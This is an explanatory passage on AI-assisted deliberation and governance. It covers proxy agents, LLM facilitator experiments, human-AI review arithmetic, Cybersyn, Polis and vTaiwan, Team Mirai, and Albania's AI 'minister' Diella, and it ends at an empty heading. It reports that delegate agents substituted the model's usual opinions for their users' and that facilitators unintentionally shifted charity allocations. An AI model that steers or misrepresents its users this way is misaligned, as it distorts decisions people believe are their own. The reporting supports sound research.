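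This suggests that the language model's usual view of a topic was replacing the user's. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may have more unusual views. But simulated Korean citizens also gave answers that were too similar, in simulations that did not involve interviews. If many agents share a model's opinion, a vote among them can look like broad public agreement when it mostly counts the same opinion many times.

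The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a final statement in ten deliberations. Two AI judges used each user's profile and opinion to estimate whether that user would prefer the statement to a plain summary by a language model. The judges also rated how close the statement came to a policy someone could carry out.

| Method | Preferred to the plain summary (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Practical detail, from 1 to 5 (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
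|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own voting | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One language model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both as representative and as practical as possible, because naming an actor or a deadline loses supporters. The two models used as judges gave very different estimates of this loss. The GPT model estimated that most users would reject the specific statement, while the Claude model estimated that it would be almost as popular as the winner of the vote. No users took part in this comparison, so it does not show which estimate was right.

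The users' absence causes other problems. People in the 2024 study said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of discussions. A person whose agent deliberates overnight hears no objections and has no chance to reconsider, unless they later read the result. The agent may bring back a statement that its owner would have accepted after an hour's discussion but now sees no reason to support. Tenants who reach an agreement this way also don't learn whether they can trust one another.

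Users are supposed to stay in charge by correcting their agents. Of 91 people whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The data don't show whether the others were satisfied or never looked. Correcting an agent's memory affects only what it writes afterwards. The agent's earlier opinions stay in the count until the user finds and edits them one by one, which takes longer the more deliberations it has joined.

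## Experiments on AI facilitators and on joint human-AI performance

A group can also do its own drafting and use an AI facilitator only to improve the discussion. Three randomised experiments published in 2026 tested such help. In a hiring task, groups with a facilitator chose the right candidate more often. In a charity task, groups with a facilitator agreed no more than groups without one. In the third, people who talked to a chatbot before a policy debate argued better.

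### A hiring decision with scattered information

Groups often choose badly because members talk about what everyone knows and leave out what only they know. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile, a task in which a group can reliably find the best option only by pooling its members' information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose among three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings on ten criteria. Everyone saw the ratings on four criteria, and each member also saw the ratings on two more that the others could not see.

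| "Exceptional" ratings visible | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the four shared criteria | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| To the first member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| To the second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| To the third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| On all ten criteria | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, and a group that discusses only the shared criteria will lean towards C. The members can discover that A is best only by exchanging their private ratings. They discussed the choice in a text chat for at least five minutes, and each earned a bonus of $1.50 if all three then voted for A.

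In 92 of the groups, the language model GPT-5 followed the chat and could intervene in three ways. It could summarise the discussion if members were losing track, nudge someone who had said little, or play devil's advocate if the group was agreeing too fast. Whenever the software found a new message, the model scored each intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. The score for a nudge rose if someone had been silent for the last eight to ten lines, and the score for devil's advocate fell if members already disagreed. The facilitator intervened only if the highest score was above 70, so it did not act on what the scoring guide described as a moderate need (60 to 70). The software discarded the intervention if someone posted while the model was writing it.

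Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) voted unanimously for A, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) with a facilitator that addressed the whole group. The result was the same when each member had a private facilitator.

The facilitator did not know the ratings or the right answer. But the instructions for the shared version listed which criteria each member held, so it knew whom to ask about teaching or funding. A facilitator of talks between states would often not know who holds which information.

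Because success required a unanimous vote, facilitation could have helped by informing the members or simply by getting them to agree. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes imply these counts:

| Groups | All voted for A | All voted for B or all for C | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

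When groups agreed, they were right about 65 percent of the time without a facilitator and 69 percent with one, so most of the gain came from turning split votes into unanimous ones. About three-quarters of the extra unanimous votes went to A, the right candidate, whereas a random choice would have been right a third of the time. A few more groups also agreed on a wrong candidate.

The transcripts support this reading. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private ratings of A, compared with 1.7 for groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a statistically clear increase, yet they succeeded as often as groups with the shared facilitator. The private messages may have helped people accept evidence against their first choice.

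### When everyone starts out wrong

An earlier experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), tested groups whose members already agreed. The 281 groups of five each chose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. The 30 available facts together favoured Eldoron, but each member's share favoured its rival, Myloria. In some groups, the older model GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, encouraging everyone to speak and keeping track of pros and cons.

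These groups mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator. All five members contributed something new in 61 percent of these groups, compared with 39 percent of those without a facilitator. But only 23 percent of these groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of those without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants without special training, did not significantly improve the choices either.

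Of the 281 groups, 254 were unanimous, so disagreement was not the obstacle. A lack of information was not the only obstacle either, because in 63 percent of the groups with an AI facilitator, a simple count of the pros and cons that members mentioned would have favoured Eldoron. Across the experiment, facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with a group's choice than facts about Eldoron were.

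Differences in the model, the timing of messages and the size of the groups could also have contributed to the different results, as could the fact that GPT-4o had no instruction to play devil's advocate. But the starting beliefs matter for anyone who wants to use a facilitator on an environmental problem. A fishery close to collapse resembles the host-city task if every harbour has good catches and only a few skippers have noticed the cod crowding together.

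### Dividing money among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine real charities. They had to weigh causes such as eye surgery and rainforests, and counting ratings cannot settle which deserves more money. In each of three rounds, members privately proposed a split among three charities, talked for five minutes and proposed a split again. The closer a group's final proposals were to one another, the more weight the group had in the actual donations.

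The first study, with 204 people, compared three AI models. In the second, 675 people took part in one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for specific problems, such as members agreeing without giving reasons. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

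The facilitators did not make participation more equal either. The three members together took about 14 turns per round with a facilitator and 15 without, and the spread of turns among them barely changed. Participants still preferred rounds with a facilitator, and many of those who did said it had included everyone. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

The evidence for the illusion is mixed. Participants' average rating of how far they had felt heard was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. Participants as a whole did not feel more included with a facilitator, so the illusion appears mainly in the reasons people gave for their preference. Counting turns also doesn't measure whether anyone took up a quiet member's idea.

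The facilitators did change where the money went. Compared with rounds without a facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. In the transcripts, the facilitators repeated splits that members had proposed, including extreme ones. This may explain the change, because a repeated number can become the starting point for the rest of the discussion. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and comparing nine charities under two facilitators will sometimes produce a difference by chance, but chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

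Nobody can say whether the fund received too little with a facilitator or too much without one, but the change is a problem for human-AI coupling because nobody chose it. If a town divided 1 million euros among three programmes, a shift of 5.5 percentage points would move 55,000 euros. To detect the shift, the council would have to hold some discussions without the facilitator and compare the budgets, because asking residents whether they agreed with one another or liked the process would not reveal it.

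Designers can at least make facilitators less intrusive. Participants complained most often that the summarising facilitator interrupted too much. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a model derive its own facilitation rules from recorded conversations, then tested it in 462 new ones. It spoke about 25 percent less often than facilitators with instructions written by the researchers. Participants reported less friction and more comfort in speaking, and groups were about as productive. But the researchers compared groups from two separate rounds of data collection, and because every group had a facilitator, the results do not show that facilitation is better than none.

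### Talking to a chatbot before the discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that talks to people only before the group discussion, so it cannot repeat one member's proposal to the rest of the group. The study had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

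Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew rather than assumed, and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video. An AI model later scored the group's messages on, among other things, how well participants justified their positions, how they treated counterarguments and whether they looked for common ground.

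Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected in writing. The first difference means about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The gain was concentrated in groups whose members initially disagreed, where it was 0.38. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

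The same model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. If the chatbot taught people to argue in a style that the model scores highly, some of the gain could reflect style instead of quality. The researchers found that the scores agreed well with those of another Google model and with human checks of 108 messages. But the effect is small enough that even a slight bias could account for part of it.

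Li and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot steered people overall. By the end, opinions had moved about as far, and in the same direction, in all three conditions. Compared with people who had watched the video, those who had used the chatbot changed their minds more before the discussion and less during it. The result applies to a chatbot with neutral instructions. A party to a negotiation would also need to know what instructions the other parties' chatbots had received.

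### Why the results differ

The amount of disagreement in a group explains more of the results than whether the task has a correct answer. Half of the hiring groups without a facilitator ended with a split vote, so there was much for a facilitator to resolve. The charity groups agreed closely anyway. The host-city task had a correct answer, but the groups usually agreed on the wrong city, and facilitation did not improve the choice. The reflective chatbot also helped mainly when members disagreed.

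The researchers also measured different things. The hiring experiment measured agreement and accuracy, the charity studies measured only agreement, and the reflection study scored the discussion but not any decision. A group can justify its views well and listen politely, yet choose a policy that fails. When members' values conflict, closer agreement can mean that the weakest member gave in.

Timing is harder to assess, because nobody has compared giving help before a discussion with giving it during one on the same task. A chatbot that helps only beforehand avoids the suspected cause of the steering in the charity studies, but it cannot detect when a member falls silent.

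The hiring and charity groups also had a reason to agree, because agreement earned them a bonus or more influence over the donations. Trawler owners and inshore fishers who want the same cod have no such shared reward. The experiments therefore give better evidence about scattered information and mild differences of opinion than about opposing interests.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

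In all these experiments, people made the decisions without a recommendation from the AI. In many other arrangements, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, as with the minister who signs the cod quota. The pair might do better than either would alone, since each can catch the other's mistakes.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems were not generative AI. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means people working with AI did worse.

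| People with AI compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better alone, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better alone, when creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The better alone, when people outperformed the AI | +0.46 |
| The better alone, when the AI outperformed people | −0.54 |

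The figure for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though it was clearly better than the figure for choices. The last two rows show the most important pattern. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

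People working with generative AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new synthesis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results also included a test of the AI alone. In these, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. Because the synthesis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models in it are older than those in use today. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, the AI will be better than the person in more pairs, and in such pairs human involvement has usually lowered accuracy.

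One explanation is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 told participants the correct answers during the task. When people received the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both, the pair did better by 0.30, though this estimate comes from 24 results and is compatible with no difference. No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the contrast.

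Even if feedback works, it will help least where results are slow to appear. A doctor may learn within days whether a scan showed a tumour, but a minister may wait years to learn whether a quota was right. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues add in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) that better explanations and interfaces cannot solve the whole problem, because performance also depends on factors such as whether the people involved agree on the goal.

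### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A human reviewer corrects 40 percent of the errors, leaving 30, but also overrides 4 percent of the 950 right answers, adding 38 new errors. Together they make 68 errors, 18 more than the AI alone.

This reviewer is ten times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but the example of the 100 fishing quotas requires 19 times. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors would help only if they overrode fewer than about 2.1 percent of the right answers.

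The same reviewer would have been useful with a weaker system:

| Errors by the AI alone, per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 46 |

The reviewer stops helping once the AI makes fewer than about 91 errors per 1,000. A review that helped at first could therefore become harmful after an organisation upgrades its AI, even though the reviewer has not changed.

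The reviewer's skill may change too. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) sort decisions by whether the person, the AI and the final answer were right. In their analysis, a pair can outperform both its members only if each can correct some of the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI discourages people from correcting it. In the example, the share of errors the reviewer catches might then fall below 40 percent.

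Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. The reviewer prevents 20 errors and causes 38, so the review is still worthwhile if a prevented error would have done more than 1.9 times as much harm as a wrong override. This could easily be true of a fishery, where wrongly rejecting a safe quota loses a season's extra catch and wrongly accepting a dangerous one may destroy the stock. It would not be true if the override could itself be dangerous, for example when a minister raises a quota that the system had set correctly.

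A better division of labour can also help. Suppose the software picks out the 100 decisions about which the AI is least sure, and these include 35 of its 50 errors. A reviewer with the same habits who checks only these will correct 14 errors and add about 3, reducing the total number of errors from 50 to about 39. However, nobody checks the other 15 errors, about which the AI was confident. The example fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that finding was a correlation.

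### What a human veto is for

These calculations assume that each decision has a right answer, but a choice between harbours has none. If an AI system estimates fish stocks better than the ministry's staff, a general power to overrule its estimates will probably make them less accurate. In that case, the minister's right to reject the quota must rest mainly on normative authority.

An experiment that scored the minister against the system's target would miss this distinction. Suppose the system finds the quota that gives the largest safe catch, and the minister chooses a lower one to protect a village that depends on seal-watching. That choice would be scored as an error, even though the minister understood the forecast and had a different goal.

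A ministry could therefore ask officials to state which kind of objection they are making. If an official thinks an estimate is wrong, the ministry can later compare the objection with what happened and limit such overrides if they do more harm than good. If the official disagrees with the goal, the official should have to defend the choice in public, because accuracy is the wrong test for it, and the system should recalculate the quota for the new goal.

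An official who dislikes a forecast can present the objection as a matter of values. Objections to a forecast and objections about values also overlap, since deciding how much risk of collapse to accept requires an estimate of that risk. Publishing the forecast alongside the official's reasons would make such a pretence easier to spot but would not prevent it.

Another argument for a veto over facts is that an average over past cases is weak evidence of how a system will behave when conditions change or someone tampers with it, and a person might stop a disaster that the average does not include. However, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists failure to step in on unfamiliar cases among the common weaknesses of human reviewers, along with a loss of vigilance after a long run of accurate outputs. A ministry that keeps the veto for emergencies would need to rehearse using it in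 simulated failures, as airlines train pilots for engine fires that most will never face.

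## Systems that governments, parties and public bodies have used

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, a government has to deal with the consequences of its decisions and with the people who opposed them. Public bodies have tried coordination aids on real problems for more than fifty years, though the earliest systems were too simple to count as AI.

### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, and the socialist government nationalised companies faster than it could learn to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a senior official at the state development corporation, contacted Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to management. By the following year, Beer and a Chilean team had a prototype with four modules:

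- Cybernet, a network of telex machines that carried typed messages between state-run companies and the capital, Santiago
- Cyberstride, statistical software that checked figures from the factories for signs of trouble
- CHECO, a simulator of the national economy for trying out policies
- an operations room with seven swivel chairs, whose armrest buttons controlled screens of charts

Engineers first drew a flow chart of each factory to find its bottlenecks, relying on what its workers knew about the machines. Each factory then sent in a few numbers every day, such as its output and how many workers were absent. Beer turned these into ratios. Suppose a cotton mill makes 60 tonnes of cloth, could make 80 with what it has, and could make 100 without its bottlenecks. Beer called 60/80, or 0.75, its productivity and 80/100, or 0.8, its latency. The product of the two, 0.6, is its performance.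 A fall in productivity suggests a problem in the daily running of the mill, while a low latency suggests that investment would help. The ratios have no units, so officials could compare a mill with a copper mine.

Cyberstride followed each ratio over time and estimated whether the latest change was a chance blip, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. If the change looked serious, the factory received an alert first and had a set time to solve the problem. If the ratio had not recovered by then, the alert went up a level, from the firm to its branch of industry, then to the sector, and finally to the top of the state economy. A mill would repair a broken loom itself, for example, while a national shortage of cotton would be referred to officials in Santiago.

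The rule divided authority by time, so the deadlines mattered as much as the software. A factory is largely independent if it has two weeks to respond before the government is told, but with a one-hour deadline the government hears about almost everything.

### The truckers' strike and the dispute over control

The system's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners across the country went on strike against the government. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. Gustavo Silva, who worked on energy at the development corporation, recalled that the machines helped them supply the city using only about 200 trucks. The network carried messages, and people in Santiago decided where the trucks should go. The strikers could contest those decisions only by continuing the strike.

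The telex network seems to have helped the government withstand the strike. But the strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into the cabinet, and nobody knows what would have happened without the network.

The government never used the other modules regularly. By May 1973 about 27 percent of the nationalised companies, which earned half the sector's revenue, had some connection to the system, but engineers had fully modelled only about twenty factories. The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973 and later destroyed the operations room.

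People still argue over whether Cybersyn would have spread control or concentrated it. Beer wanted to give workers more say over their factories. Raúl Espejo, who managed the project's operations, argued that its tools could work only in a society built on autonomy, and that this requirement guarded against rule by technicians. The journalist Evgeny Morozov, by contrast, saw it as a forerunner of how companies such as Uber use data to monitor supply and demand. In "Cybernetic Revolutionaries" (2011), the historian Eden Medina found that the engineers often dealt with managers instead of workers, despite the project's aims.

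The part of the system that worked during the strike served a command centre in the capital, which suggests that the system concentrated control. This is weak evidence about normal times, because most organisations centralise in an emergency. The design gave factories the first chance to act, but a government could have removed that chance by shortening the deadlines, without changing the hardware. Beer also imagined a device that would let citizens signal their satisfaction with policies announced on television, but nobody built it. Chileans who disliked the system's goals would have had to rely on their unions and votes.

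### How Polis finds groups and agreement

Polis, open-source software first released in 2012, collects opinions, whereas Cybersyn collected facts about factories. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. They cannot reply to one another, which prevents personal attacks but also keeps them from answering arguments.

The software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, so each person's votes form a row of numbers. A row covering 100 statements has too many dimensions to plot, so the software uses a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most. It then places everyone on a flat map, with people who vote alike close together.

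Next, the software sorts participants into groups, without requiring them to say which side they are on. It picks a few points as centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates people most clearly.

To find agreement across the groups, Polis gives each statement the score

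(*A*₁ + 1)/(*N*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1)/(*N*₂ + 2) × …,

where *N*₁ is the number of people in the first group who voted on the statement, *A*₁ is the number who agreed, and there is one fraction for each group. The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of early votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose 80 passengers and 20 taxi drivers vote on two statements.

| Statement | Passengers who agree | Taxi drivers who agree | Everyone | Score |
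|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a car may carry paying passengers | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Every paid ride must have insurance | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.54 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores far higher because both groups like it.

This protection depends on how the software draws the groups. If it put all 100 people in one group, the first statement would score 0.79 and the second 0.75, and the majority would win again. Polis also gives every group the same weight, whatever its size, so an organised minority gains power by voting in a way that makes the software treat it as a group. If the 20 drivers all voted against insurance, the insurance statement's score would fall to 0.03, and 20 activists who signed up together and voted as a block would have the same effect. The veto rule that Chooi and colleagues proposed for the Habermas Machine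 instead gives a minority power in proportion to its size.

### Taiwan's rules for ride-hailing

Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a consultation process that grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. A minister asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to help the public discuss new laws, and g0v built vTaiwan. One of its first subjects was Uber, whose UberX service used drivers without taxi licences.

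In 2015 the organisers published background material and opened a Polis survey for several weeks. Participants soon divided into a camp that favoured the taxi trade and one that favoured Uber. The organisers had promised to take the statements with the widest support to a meeting with the companies and ministries. A slogan for one side would not win enough support to reach that meeting, so people had a reason to write statements their opponents could accept. About 95 percent eventually agreed that the government should use the occasion to push taxi companies to match the quality of Uber's service. Compulsory insurance also had wide support.

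Officials, Uber, taxi representatives and academics then discussed the results in a meeting broadcast live. In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi that did not have to be yellow and could take bookings through an app. The app had to identify the driver and estimate the fare. Fares could not be lower than those of ordinary metered taxis.

The transport ministry held the authority throughout. Polis computed the groups and the areas of agreement, and people turned these into an agenda and then a regulation. Anyone could add a statement or vote against one, and the companies could object in public, but nobody could force the ministry to adopt the result.

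The result also did not bind Uber, which went on using unlicensed drivers. The legislature raised the maximum fine to 25 million Taiwan dollars (about 800,000 US dollars), and in February 2017 Uber suspended its service. It returned two months later with rental cars. A further rule in 2019 ended that option, and Uber moved to working with licensed taxis. The consultation had found terms that most participants could accept, but it took fines and a second regulation to make Uber, the most important party, accept them.

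### What became of vTaiwan

vTaiwan reports that 80 percent of the 26 national issues it discussed led to government action. That would be about 21 issues, though "action" can mean anything from a new law to a minor change in guidance. Ministries did not have to take part or to follow the results, and by 2018 critics, including an opposition legislator, complained that the process had no teeth. It lost momentum, and volunteers kept it going on a smaller scale. More people used Join, a government website that also runs Polis surveys, where a petition with 5,000 signatures obliges the responsible ministry to respond.

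Polis needed a lot of human work to screen statements and explain the results, and language models can now do much of this. In "Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis" (2023), Christopher Small, Colin Megill and colleagues, some of whom had created Polis, suggested using models to sort statements by topic, write summaries and predict how people would vote on statements they had not seen. They warned that a summary can misrepresent a group. Predicted votes could also drift towards the model's usual view, as the opinions of HABERMOLT's agents did.

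vTaiwan's volunteers tried such tools in 2023, in a project about public control of AI that OpenAI funded. The following year, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the people who responded to discuss fraudulent online advertisements. They met in small groups on Stanford's platform, with its automated moderator, and language models helped summarise what they had said. A law passed that July made large platforms verify who pays for their advertisements. Random invitations make this panel harder for an organised group to flood than an open survey. However, deepfake advertisements had already angered the public, so the legislature might have acted anyway.

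A county in Kentucky used Polis in 2025 to prepare a 25-year plan, with language models from Google to sort and summarise the ideas. About a tenth of residents took part. Of the 3,940 ideas, 2,370 (60 percent) had the agreement of more than 80 percent of respondents. Agreement is easier to reach when voters don't have to choose between ideas. A resident can approve a new park, a wider road and lower taxes, and Polis will list all three as popular without showing that the county can't afford them together. The county's officials still had to set priorities, and people are more likely to disagree about those.

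### Team Mirai

Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses such tools, has won seats in both houses of parliament. Its founder, Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, started the party in May 2025 and won an upper-house seat that July. In the lower-house election of 8 February 2026, the party fielded 14 candidates and used a chatbot to explain its proposals and collect feedback on them, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026). It won 11 of the 465 seats, more than twice its target of five.

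One way a citizen's conversation with a chatbot can reach parliament is through the manifesto of the party Team Mirai. The party keeps it on GitHub, a website where programmers propose changes to shared code. Few voters would know how to use GitHub, so they can tell a chatbot what they want and it files the change request for them, as Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* explains. The party decides whether to accept the request, and it revised the manifesto in response to such requests even during a campaign.

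The other route is Mirai Gikai ("future assembly"), a website that explains the bills before parliament in plain language and answers questions about them. People affected by a bill can submit their opinions, and the party's legislators use these when they question ministers. In an interview with HuffPost Korea by 조 (2026), in *[허프 인터뷰] 일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, Anno claimed that such questions had drawn answers from the government and changed policy, but he did not name a bill. The party also counts more than 25,000 exchanges in which its AI answered voters' questions about policy, though this figure does not measure whether the questions changed anything.

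With the second route, it is easier to ask questions than to pass laws. A group in the lower house needs 20 members to introduce an ordinary bill and 50 for one that affects the budget, so Team Mirai needs allies for either. In April Anno said the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had little incentive to make concessions, given the size of its majority (Jiji Press, *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested*, 2026).

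Team Mirai's software may spread more widely than the party's electoral support. It is open source, and Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026) reports that the ruling Liberal Democrats agreed to start using Gikai and a tool that makes political funding easier to follow. Team Mirai also gained about 5 million dollars of public funding. Anno says that improving decisions in other parties and in local government would be a greater success than winning seats. The agreement is promising, though it does not show that the Liberal Democrats will listen to what Gikai collects.

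One flaw in Mirai Gikai is that the same person can submit many opinions. If 1,000 people each send one and 50 campaigners each send 40, the campaigners account for two-thirds of the total. The party plans to check identities through My Number, Japan's national identification scheme. This would stop repeat submissions, but people might be less frank if they feared that the state could link their opinions to them. The sample would also still be unrepresentative, because it would consist of people who like discussing legislation with software.

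As in any party, members decide which suggestions to adopt, legislators speak and vote, and voters can remove those legislators. Because the manifesto's history is public, people whose suggestions are rejected can see what the party did change and file another request, but they have no right of appeal. A party may reasonably reject a popular idea that conflicts with its principles, so a high rejection rate would not prove that the consultation was a sham.

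### Diella's powers and legal standing

Albania's government announced a far larger transfer of authority in September 2025, when it said that an AI-generated minister would take charge of a new portfolio for public tenders, according to The Standard's *Diella*. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that the appointment would end corruption in government contracts, a major obstacle to Albania's joining the European Union. The system, named Diella after the Albanian word for sun, had started that January as a chatbot.

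Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the presidential decrees behind the appointment. They argued that the government had created a ministry and assigned it powers with no basis in the constitution or the law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request. It also stated that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

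The court's full decision followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court held that Diella is a computer program without legal capacity or rights. It processes data in public procurement and is legally neither a minister nor a ministry, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The disputed provisions have legal effect only for the prime minister and create no new powers, so the court concluded that it could not review them in the way the lawmakers wanted. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

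The decision prevents one kind of accountability gap, because no official can claim that Diella, as minister, made the choice. Responsibility stays with the people who sign contracts and, politically, with Rama. But the decision also lets the government keep calling Diella a minister. People who hear that an incorruptible minister supervises tenders may trust the tenders more than they have legal reason to, and because Diella has no powers, no one can accuse it of exceeding them.

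### What Diella has done

So far, Diella has mostly presented procurement reform rather than carried it out. It appeared before parliament in September 2025. In November 2026 it introduced a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported. In a speech about the same model, Rama said the government was only now ready to begin work on the new electronic procurement system. The government's summary, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. In an undated notice from the same agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is the autumn of the following year.

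Under Rama's plan, Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so that bidders would not have to collect certificates from different offices. This is useful clerical work, and mistakes in it should be fairly easy to find. Rama also wants Diella to oversee how officials write technical specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids.

Specifications need more care, because they can decide who wins a tender before anyone bids. Suppose a city wants 50 buses and the system proposes a battery size that only one manufacturer offers. The officials could compare the bids honestly and sign the contract themselves, but they would have no real choice. A losing company could use the ordinary appeals procedure, but to prove that the specification was unfair, it might need to know how the system had produced it. The government has promised that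 Diella's decisions will be open to audit. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) noted that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

The same report describes a criminal investigation into the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets. The agency's two directors were placed under house arrest in December 2025, according to Vox News' *How "Diella" was used by Kremlin propaganda to spread disinformation*. By mid-August, prosecutors had charged them and two company owners but indicted nobody. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) covers the arrest later that month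 of a businessman whom prosecutors had earlier declared wanted.

These are allegations, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. They matter for Diella because whoever maintains such a system can alter its data or criteria. Prosecutors also suspect that in 2025 somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Such intimidation can stop people from using their right to contest decisions, however good the software is.

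In another dispute, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government in 2026, alleging that it had used her face and voice for Diella without permission. The government denies this. Whatever the outcome, the case shows that the law already places responsibility for Diella on the state, since a program cannot be a defendant.

### Computers in global negotiations

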